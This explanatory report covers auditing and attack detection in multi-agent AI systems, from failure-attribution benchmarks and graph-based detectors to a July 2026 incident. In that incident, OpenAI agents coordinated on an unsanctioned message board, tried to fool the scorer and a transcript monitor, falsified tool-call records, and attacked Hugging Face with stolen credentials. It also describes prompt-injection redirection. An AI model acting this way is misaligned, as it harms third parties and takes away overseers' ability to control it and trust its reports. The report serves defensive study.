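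The agent needs evidence from the log to repair the job, so it cannot avoid the attack by ignoring the log. Stronger passwords would not help either, since nobody has stolen any credentials. The agent went beyond its debugging task, and the cluster's controls do not usually record the limits of such a task.

The problem is harder to detect when several agents share the work. In an example from Li, one agent writes a file, another reads protected data, and a third sends the material to an approved model provider. Each step could look ordinary in that agent's own log.

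A DelegateGuard-style grant limited to project A would block the agent from reading project B, but it would not necessarily stop an instruction to run an expensive and pointless job within project A. A debugging agent may need to rerun jobs, so the grant could permit the operation, data and destination. To block the pointless job, the check would also need a spending limit or a judgement about whether that run could help.

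Li's position paper explains why account records are not enough, but it reports no measurements, so it provides no evidence of how often agents get redirected or how well any defence works. Li is developing a benchmark called TaskBound, which would pair each task with an explicit policy and test whether agents finish the work, whether hostile text redirects them, and whether defences leave them usable.

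The Medicare case differs from Li's example because the published accounts mention no attacker or planted instruction. The agent ran into difficulty and found its own way past a restriction. Comparing the agent's actions with its task could help in both situations, since the comparison does not depend on why the agent departed from its task.

### When the request leaves the limits open

The question about skin medicines specified what to find but not where to look or which methods to use. If OpenAI had limited the agent to a short list of websites, the list might have left out the one with the answer. If it had allowed the agent to read any public website, the Medicare portal, a sensible place to look, would have qualified. A gateway that recorded only "read from a permitted website" might then have let the harmful instructions through. To block them, it would have had to detect that the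 agent was no longer asking for statistics and was making the server run commands.

OpenAI's review found activity on three other Australian websites, described by IT-Online, that is harder to classify:

| Website | What OpenAI's agents did | Would a request for public statistics cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Queried the data behind charts directly | Probably, since the data they downloaded appear to have been public |
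| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Made requests through a public map tool that supplies credentials to browsers, and received system settings and logs | Debatable |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics and system settings | Unclear, according to OpenAI, because it depends on the agency's access policies |
| Services Australia | Ran commands and retrieved internal files | No |

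The Services Australia case is the clearest, even though the request did not mention hacking. OpenAI had no right to read the agency's internal files, so it could not have given an agent that right, however it worded the task. In effect, the narrowing rule also applies to the root grant, so a user cannot authorise an agent to do more than the user may do. On someone else's server, the owner decides what the user may do. This doesn't settle the Victorian case, where the owner's policy was unclear.

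A website's refusal can help show what its owner does not allow. The agent turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that a blocked request should not quietly become a reason to find another route. A monitor could pause an agent after a refusal and require a review of its next steps. But honest researchers also try a second source when the first is closed, so the monitor would have to distinguish looking elsewhere from trying to get past a restriction.

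More detailed instructions help only if they cover the relevant actions. OpenAI (2026) reports that in the British test, the prompt named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI also gave the agents internet access to download tools, but did not tell them what else they could use it for. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and used a credential that another agent had left in public. AISI judged this outside the task.

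A monitor that blocked everything the prompt did not permit could have stopped those actions, but it could also have blocked the downloads for which AISI had opened the connection. A monitor that blocked only the listed systems could have missed the actions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within the intended limits, so a monitor that compared its actions with the prompt would have relied on a faulty description of what AISI wanted. AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompts do not explain all of it.

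Even an exact match between an action and a task can be misleading. In a separate test by the security company Irregular, OpenAI models were instructed to find hidden information in a simulated environment and told that they had no internet access. But a configuration error had left them connected to the internet, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. One model attacked the real site. A check that compared only the target's name with the assignment would have approved the attack.

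One remedy is to ask the user whenever a task seems to require a new permission. DelegateGuard's design requires confirmation from the user or an organisational rule before a grant can include an outside destination. This is practical when someone is waiting for a contract summary, but much less practical across billions of training and evaluation runs. Li leaves open how researchers should define the limits of exploratory work and how much that choice would affect security results.

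OpenAI instead removed live internet access from the research environments involved, where its agents now read stored copies of web pages. An agent that can only read a copy cannot send commands to the original server, however broad its task. The restriction also hinders legitimate research, because an agent may be unable to use a statistics portal that produces tables only on request.

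## Finding the responsible agent in a complete log: the Who&When experiments

A complete log helps only if someone can find the right line in it, as OpenAI's first review of the Medicare breach suggests. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models do this in a simpler situation. After a team of agents gives a wrong answer, the model has to name the agent and the step responsible, a task known as failure attribution. The logs contain mistakes rather than attacks, but the results matter for security because investigators used AI to read transcripts after the Hugging Face incident.

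### 184 failures and three annotators

The Who&When dataset contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks are real-world questions from two public tests, GAIA and AssistantBench. A program called CaptainAgent built 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The remaining system is Microsoft's Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator assigns work to agents that browse the web or read files. Its logs have 5 to 130 steps. Every log contains the full conversation between the agents, including the orchestrator's instructions.

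Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the agent mainly responsible, the step where it went wrong and the reason. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels and discussed those cases until everyone agreed. They then checked one another's work. The labeling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. If an agent had failed to find something online, the expert had to visit the same websites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

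### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to read the logs in three ways:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

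The table averages the published results over both types of system, and over tests that did and did not give the model the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's abstract reports that "the best method" reached 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the step where the failure occurred, but these figures come from different methods. When the model read the whole log at once, it had enough context to compare the agents, but it found the step less often than random guessing would. It found the step slightly more often when it read one step at a time, though it had to judge each step before seeing the consequences.

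On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found the right step in close to 0% of cases. Accuracy also fell when the model was not given the correct answer. On the short CaptainAgent logs, the step-by-step method's accuracy dropped from 25.5% to 15.3%. An investigator looking into an unauthorised action may have no correct answer to compare with.

When the model first named an agent from the whole log and then examined only that agent's steps, it found the right step in 12.3% of the Magentic-One logs, compared with 7.9% for the step-by-step method alone. The combined method used almost nine times as much text as reading the log once. The all-at-once method came within five steps of the mistake in 43% of these logs, which could at least direct a person to the right part of the log.

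All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible in Magentic-One. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve, even though the methods would often identify the wrong agent in an individual case.

### Better results from the same logs

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, used the same 184 logs and obtained much better results. Their method, dependency-guided failure attribution, has a language model work through a log in four stages:

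1. It links each step to the earlier steps it used, such as a tool's result or an instruction from another agent.
2. It lists steps that may have violated the task's requirements.
3. It traces where each suspected error came from and how later steps used or corrected it.
4. It compares the candidates and chooses the step whose correction would have made the task succeed.

In one example, the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. A web-browsing agent retrieved a table at step 12, another agent compared the rankings at step 16, and the wrong answer, five instead of six, appeared at step 19. The table was right, but the second agent had left out *Demon Slayer*, so DeFA identified step 16 as the source of the error, as the human experts had.

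Deng and colleagues also ran seven competing methods. These are the results for some of them with GLM-5.2, the model that gave DeFA its highest scores:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% |
| ErrorProbe, the best competitor for the step | 59.8% | 43.5% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The 2025 and 2026 averages are not quite comparable, because Deng and colleagues count every log equally, which gives more weight to the short ones. Averaged the same way, the best step result from 2025 rises from 14.2% to about 16.5%, so most of the improvement remains. Part of that improvement comes from newer models, since binary search alone rose from about 16% to 31.5%. DeFA still named the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases, and on logs of 33 to 130 steps it found the right step only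 17.2% of the time.

The links between steps seem to matter a lot. When Deng and colleagues removed them from the final comparison but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy in identifying the responsible step fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. DeFA has to infer these links from the conversation, including which work answered which assignment. A delegation log would supply the links between assignments and work directly, although the experiment does not show how much that would help.

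Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, attribute poor results in failure attribution to information missing from the logs. DeFA's results, obtained from unchanged logs, suggest that this is only part of the explanation. But even a log that contains every message can mislead a reader about what an agent knew. During long tasks, the software around an agent often replaces earlier messages with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. If a summary dropped Dana's €200 limit, a reader who saw the limit earlier in the log would probably blame the booking agent for ignoring it. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording the input and output of each summary, along with the responsible principal and the authority in force.

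DeFA scored highest on a different dataset, Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), each was made by inserting one error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. The correct label is therefore known without human judgement. On 300 text logs from this set, DeFA found the right step in 80.3%, and it named the right agent in 85.4% of the 89 logs suitable for testing agent accuracy. However, the simple all-at-once method also found the right step in 69.7% of the 300 logs, compared with 17.9% of the original Who&When logs, so the inserted errors seem much easier to find.

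Tests on such data must also avoid giving away the answer. *BLADE* (2026), which tests another attribution method, removes information that reveals where the errors were inserted and withholds the correct answers to the tasks.

### What counts as the decisive error

Who&When defines responsibility by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let τ be the record of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent *i* made a mistake at step *t*. Replace that action with a correct one, keep all the earlier steps, and adjust the later ones. Call the new run τ′. The mistake was decisive if

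Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest is the decisive one. In the film example, the comparison at step 16 was the decisive mistake because correcting it changes the answer from five to six.

The definition depends heavily on how much the later steps may change. Suppose agents make two unrelated mistakes, at steps 3 and 9, and either one would ruin the answer. If we correct step 3 but leave step 9 unchanged, the run still fails, so no single correction is enough. Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness", which would make step 3 decisive. Read literally, this rule could make even a harmless early slip decisive, because everything after it becomes correct. In practice, the experts avoided this by choosing the most serious mistakes, which required judgement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)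 allows for this by combining several people's judgements and accepting more than one step as a cause of failure.

Some newer methods run the task again with a correction to test whether it would have changed the outcome. Agents vary from run to run, so one successful rerun would be weak evidence. An investigator also could not safely repeat a break-in on the real server.

The agent that acted may also differ from the one whose assignment led to the action. In Anthropic's research system, an orchestrator gave a vague instruction about the semiconductor shortage, and a sub-agent researched the wrong year. A clearer instruction would have prevented this, but a more sensible reading of the instruction might have too, so even a complete log can leave it unclear which agent was responsible. If the instruction counts as a mistake, the orchestrator is responsible because it acted first; otherwise,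 the sub-agent is.

The same rule gives mixed results for the customer table in the first section:

| What happened | Who could have prevented the export | Agent the rule names |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 4 asked agent 7 without authority | Agent 4, by not asking; agent 7, by refusing | Agent 4 |
| A complaint contained a hidden instruction | The complaint's author; agent 7, by ignoring the instruction | Agent 7 |

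The first result is sensible, and an investigator with only the record of the export would have missed it. The second identifies the agent that the attacker deceived but leaves out the attacker, who is not one of the agents in the log.

Agent-level accuracy can also overstate how well a method traces an assignment. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a prediction counts as correct if it names the right agent, even at the wrong step. If an orchestrator gives 20 instructions in one run, naming the orchestrator does not show which instruction caused the failure.

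### Detectors that treat messages as a graph

Failure attribution begins after someone notices a failure, but malicious work may look successful, as when an agent finishes its assigned task and also steals a database. Several security methods therefore look for suspicious agents while a system is running, using a graph in which agents are nodes and the messages between them are edges.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, trained such a detector on simulated conversations in which they had told some agents to spread false information. The training data included labels showing which agents were attackers. After each round, the detector converts the agents' messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that sent it messages and estimates the probability that the agent is under attack. It then cuts the outgoing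 connections of suspicious agents.

In a test with agents in different roles, G-Safeguard recognised attackers with over 80% accuracy. It also reduced the spread of false information in most experiments. In one prompt injection test with GPT-4o-mini agents connected in a chain, the share giving wrong or malicious answers after three rounds fell from 46% to 27.5%. But when the attack used tools and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share rose in all four network layouts, for example from 21% to 29% in a chain.

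*BlindGuard*, by Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), needs no examples of attacks. It trains on normal conversations and creates artificial anomalies by adding random noise to the numbers that represent some agents' messages. In use, it gives a higher score to agents whose representations, which include their neighbours' messages and the system as a whole, differ more from those of the other agents. This allows a fairer test on unfamiliar attacks. The following scores are AUC values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

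| Test with GPT-4o-mini agents | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Main tests, across attack types and layouts | 0.94–1.00 | 0.60–0.94 |
| Trained on prompt injection data, tested on corrupted memory | 0.60–0.64 | 0.73–0.79 |

G-Safeguard's advantage disappeared when the type of attack changed. BlindGuard performed about as well as before on corrupted memory because it had never relied on labelled attacks. However, a much simpler method that only compared the agents' text scored 0.71 to 0.75 on corrupted memory, against 0.73 to 0.76 for BlindGuard in the main tests. The graph therefore added little for that attack, though it helped more with prompt injection in three of the four layouts.

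These scores do not give a false-alarm rate for ordinary use. Miao and colleagues attacked exactly three agents in every test and had BlindGuard flag the three with the highest scores, so whenever it missed an attacker, it flagged a normal agent instead. In a system with no attackers, the same rule would always flag three normal agents. They also tried a fixed threshold, which avoids this problem. For that version, they measured how far attacks spread but not how many normal agents it flagged.

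Agents that divide a task also have good reasons to differ, so a sub-agent checking legal documents will write differently from one analysing sales even if both are behaving properly. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) notes that the original G-Safeguard tests used agents with the same role. It tested both detectors in recommender systems and found that BlindGuard only moderately reduced the spread of false information among the agents representing users.

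*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes tools as well as agents in its graph and combines language models with fixed rules. It checks individual agents, the messages between them, and whole sequences of actions. It compares these sequences with a library of attack patterns that a language model drafts and security experts revise, so it does not need a training set of labelled attackers. The library is less useful for a new kind of attack, although the checks on single agents and messages might still detect it.

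The pattern of delegation may not be enough to reveal an attack, as one of He and colleagues' examples shows. An email assistant classifies a message, passes it to an agent that writes a reply, and sends the reply. An attack that makes the assistant send false information follows the same path as an ordinary automatic reply. SentinelAgent could distinguish the two by checking the content and the recipient. He and colleagues demonstrated SentinelAgent on this assistant and on Magentic-One, but two case studies are too few to establish how often it would catch attacks or raise false alarms.

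G-Safeguard and BlindGuard also can't act until an attack has affected at least one agent. A successor, *SAIGuard* (2026), simulates the agents' communication to intervene earlier. Another successor, *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), searches for anomalies at two levels and aims to explain its alerts. Explanations could save reviewers time, because most alerts may be false even if the detector is very accurate.

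### Ten malicious delegations in a million

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 delegations, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- Real alerts: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alerts: 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000
- Chance that an alert is real: 9.5 ÷ 10,009.5 ≈ 0.095%

The company would receive about 10,000 alerts, of which 9 or 10 would be for malicious delegations. If each review took 27 minutes, as each Who&When label did, the work would take about 4,500 hours, or more than two years for one full-time employee. Reviewers could probably dismiss many alerts faster, but they might become careless after hundreds of false ones.

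Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching the last malicious delegation:

| Malicious delegations caught | Harmless delegations flagged | Total alerts | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | about 10,010 | 9 or 10 |
| 100% | 1% | about 10,010 | 10 |
| 95% | 0.01% | about 110 | 9 or 10 |
| 50% | 0.001% | about 15 | 5 |

A company with few reviewers might prefer the last detector, even though it misses half of the attacks. For half of its alerts to be real, a detector that catches 95% of attacks could wrongly flag only about one harmless delegation in 100,000. A few hundred test examples could not establish a rate that low, so the company would have to measure it on a very large number of its own harmless delegations.

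### Grouping alerts by lineage

A delegation log lets reviewers group alerts that trace back to the same original request. Suppose the million delegations came from 50,000 requests, 20 per request. Reviewers could open one case per request and read the principal's words once, instead of examining each alert separately.

How much this would help depends on whether false alarms occur together. The table compares two possibilities for the first detector, using assumed figures:

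| Pattern of false alarms | Harmless requests with at least one alert | Harmless requests with at least three alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Spread at random | about 9,100 | about 50 |
| In groups of ten from the same request | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

If false alarms occur at random, grouping alone barely reduces the number of cases. But if reviewers open only cases with at least three alerts, about 50 harmless requests remain. They would almost certainly still find the attack if all ten malicious delegations came from one request, because about nine or ten of its delegations would raise alerts. If the ten came from ten different requests, they would probably miss all ten.

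False alarms may well occur together, since sub-agents working on the same request often handle the same unusual material. An authorised security test, for example, could trigger an alert at nearly every step. A large number of alerts would therefore no longer be good evidence of an attack, though reviewers could close them all at once after confirming the authorisation. Reviewers might do better to prioritise cases that combine an alert with another sign of trouble, such as an action outside the scope of the assignment.

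Each case would also take longer to review than a single alert, because it could involve 20 delegations. The grouping fails if attackers spread their requests over several accounts, or if agents assign work through an unsanctioned channel.

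## Tasks assigned outside official channels: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation assigned one another tasks on a message board OpenAI had not provided. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had asked for the attack. OpenAI was the principal of every agent and had given each one a single task in a security test.

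Two reports dated 26 August 2026 describe the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI. OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period and also describes the company's response.

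### A security test with unsolvable tasks

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full abilities, so it turned off the filters that stop its public products from helping with hacking. It launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 7 July. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

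Some of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents that could not make progress looked for other ways to pass, and found that the shared server that supplied their software packages also let them leave text for one another. On 8 July, one agent used it to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on this message board were among the 198 unsolved ones.

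Within hours, the agents had also worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted a flag obtained this way. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second check, in which a model would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. Much of what they did over the next four days was an attempt to understand and fool this second check, which OpenAI did not run, according to Wijk and colleagues.

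### Reconstructing who assigned what

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. The second agent named itself PHASEONE[big] and became the board's main early coordinator. The brackets in its name mark text that OpenAI redacted.

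The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July as others took over. The recipients often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 agents chosen at random and found that 9 had received work that led back to the coordinator. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 17% and 48%.

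One project shows how these chains worked. The agents wanted to know how the scorer ran, but an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer and could not see what happened next. So they looked for volunteers who would leave behind a program to report on the scorer.

| Date | Who made the request | Who received it | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 7 July | OpenAI | Every agent | Retrieve the flag with the specified vulnerability |
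| 9 July | Agent 49903 | Anyone on the board | Try this way of observing the scorer |
| By 10 July | The coordinator | Three agents in turn | Take over the research and recruit volunteers |
| Early 11 July | The recruiting side | Agent URI23816B | Run the experiment when submitting |

The last agent's program sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. If OpenAI had kept a delegation log of its official assignments, the log would have contained only the first row. The log would have been accurate, but nothing in it would have indicated that URI23816B was carrying out another agent's plan.

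None of these agents had authority to assign work, so the board's members relied on their own customs. They marked who owned a shared file, asked others to hold off and announced plans that anyone could veto. In one case, an agent wanted to replace another agent's missing file. It looked up how long a colleague had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and went ahead when nobody objected. In another case, an agent proposed something riskier and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it.

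Agents sometimes complied with requests even when doing so would hurt their own results. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or had already seen the flag, which the agents believed would disqualify them. The recruiters asked these volunteers to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One volunteer reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to postpone the experiment by two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise. Its reasoning suggests that it then agreed, but the investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

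OpenAI's training may explain part of this deference. The company trains its models to divide work through an official collaboration tool, and believes the habit carried over to settings without it. It also found that training had in rare cases rewarded agents for using improvised channels. In the run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

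### From a search for credentials to an attack by 700 agents

On 9 July, the board's founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials for the site. The next morning, an agent called 38148c found and posted some that users had accidentally exposed online. Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked, whereas OpenAI mentions 14. Neither could establish who had given 38148c the job. Wijk and colleagues think it was probably an agent called MARB051, because 38148c mentioned in its reasoning that it needed to report to MARB051.

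Early on 11 July, 38148c found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose private files. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers and became one of several coordinators that divided the attack into "lanes". The agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, possibly because something outside the test ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

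Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason the model found | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
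| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, three-quarters of the agents joined without an assignment, after reading about a promising method and deciding to use it. Even a complete log of the assignments on the board would therefore have left most decisions to join unexplained. An investigator would also have needed a record of what each agent had read before it changed course.

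### What the message board added to single transcripts

Each transcript contained one agent's actions and reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A volunteer's transcript might show that the agent shut down the program it was supposed to attack because a recruiter had asked it to, but it would not show that the coordinator had told the recruiter to find volunteers. That instruction was on the board, but the board's messages were so compressed that the investigators often couldn't understand them without the reasoning of the agents that wrote and read them. The investigators therefore needed both the transcripts and the board, with each message matched to its author.

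How well they could do this depended on how many transcripts they had. On their first two visits to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts. Of 100 messages they sampled from the board, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to their authors. OpenAI later traced six. At that stage, Wijk and colleagues were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination had been.

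For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search for agents that had used the board to select 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the earlier set. In a new sample of 100 messages, an AI model traced 93 to the exact actions that had produced them and identified the likely author of six more. With these links, the investigators could follow projects from one agent to the next. They also discovered on this visit that some of the transcripts contained falsified records.

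The board even kept records of some actions that were lost from the transcripts. The agents' machines occasionally crashed and returned to an earlier state, which erased recent entries from the agents' transcripts and memories. One agent found messages under its own name that it did not remember sending.

### Self-chosen names and shared credentials

The agents chose their own names, usually based on their task numbers, so agents with the same task could have nearly identical names, such as 23619B and 23619E. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

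Anyone on the board could also post under any name. On 13 July, an agent admitted it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action that nobody wanted. Several agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the board's text messages for the week. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but nobody had vouched for the keys, and signing a message gave an agent no authority to issue orders. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

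The investigators checked names against authors using the transcripts and found the names mostly reliable. The package server's records would have been less useful for this before July, because OpenAI had deliberately given many research agents the same credential, which creates the same problem as a shared service account. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July. Some requests could still lack an agent's identity, however, as the founder noted on 8 July that it could browse the server without logging in.

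At Hugging Face, the agents used other people's credentials, so an account log would have recorded their actions as the owners', as with the stolen API key. One agent chose a stolen credential because its account looked well established and therefore more likely to get access to a dataset.

The two companies connected their cases by comparing what the agents had left behind. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in to its systems. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same third-party account. A common identifier of the kind Kühlewind and Birkholz propose would have made the cases easier to connect, but only if something outside the agents' control had attached it to their requests.

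### The signals from May to July

The message board of 8 July followed an earlier one. On 12 May, during training, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note on the package server, asking any agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents began to find such notes the next day, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI's report describes four occasions when the company's staff or systems noticed something wrong.

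| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network led responders to ExploitGym agents, which were using the package server as a message board and a route to other systems | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
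| 5 July | The server had failed under the agents' activity, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses and restarted tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity on OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, and made the link to Hugging Face the next day |

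A lack of records does not explain these delays. The notes were on OpenAI's own server, the transcripts included the agents' reasoning, and the alerts on 27 June and 5 July worked. The records did have some gaps. When OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July, the new one started without the earlier messages, although the company had preserved the old server's storage.

When the responders decided on 27 June to let the run continue, they knew what the agents were doing. They had already found the message board and traced it to a particular test. More detailed logs might have shown them how much the agents were sharing, but they already had enough information to stop the run. This was mainly a failure to act, perhaps because they did not see the activity as dangerous.

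On 5 July, OpenAI acted quickly on the break-in, but treated it as a weakness in the server's software. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the board existed or why communication between agents mattered. Their own responders had identified the board eight days earlier. That information either had not reached the people who decided whether to restart the tests or had not been clear to them. The repairs blocked the agents' earlier route, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to exchange messages.

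The alert of 19 July came from a later break-in, in which agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. Hugging Face had shut out its attackers six days before the alert and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI therefore discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack partly because its agents went on to carry out another attack that set off an alert. The company acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

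### Falsified tool-call records

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified tool-call records, so the transcript did not match what the agent's machine had done. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that prints a particular word, but the transcript recorded a different word as the result.

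The agents wanted to make it look as if they had obtained their flags legitimately. In the reasoning that the investigators saw, they were always trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than a person. Some also tried to delete earlier log entries that would count against them. They could change copies of the logs on their own machines, but the investigators found no case of an agent altering past entries in the real transcript.

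The true share may be higher than 7%. The investigators' first search for deception found none of the falsified records, and the later search that produced the figure of 96 missed the board's founder, which had also run such a test. More skilful falsification would have been harder to find. Wijk and colleagues think they would have seen some intermediate cases if agents had gone much further, but they cannot rule out that some did.

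OpenAI's report seems to contradict this finding. It says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues explicitly say that the false results appeared in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a separate log, or if OpenAI was referring to other attempts. But if a separate log exists, it would have been better to give the investigators that one, and neither report mentions comparing it with the transcripts.

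A log is weak evidence about an agent that can change how the log is made. The agents had gained control of part of the software that carried out their tool calls, so the transcript still recorded what they claimed to run but was no longer a reliable record of what ran. Mishra and Sharad's gateway would have had the same problem if it had been on the agents' machines. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the service receiving a request should record it, which would avoid this problem. But if an action never leaves the agent's machine, the system that hosts the machine has to record it.

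Moving the log elsewhere helps only if the agent cannot get the credentials that control it. Agents had gained administrator access to the message board's server by 13 July, a week before OpenAI copied the board's contents for the investigation. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found no successful attempts, and they consider it unlikely that anyone changed the board significantly. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store of credentials, including some for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that agents used these to interfere with the monitoring.

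### What the chains of thought added about motive

From the action logs alone, the attack would have looked like ordinary data theft, but the agents' reasoning linked it to the scorer. The AI model that labelled the 100 transcripts classified about 60 of the agents as mainly wanting to understand how the scorer worked, and about 30 as mainly wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. Wijk and colleagues conclude that stealing answers was not the main purpose, whereas OpenAI presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The two motives are hard to separate because an agent could want a record of an earlier attempt for either reason.

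The agents' reasoning also showed that many of them knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. A permissions log could have shown that the attack was unauthorised, but not that the agents knew this and continued.

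A few agents held back. One concluded that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another discovered that it could use someone's email account to ask a researcher for access to a dataset, and asked the board for consent. 38148c, the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the agent that had asked obeyed. This suggests that some agents treated the board as able to grant or refuse permission, although it had no authority to do so.

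A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a person what they had seen, and none did. Some said it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. An official reporting channel might have helped a little, though the agents that saw no way to report had not looked for one.

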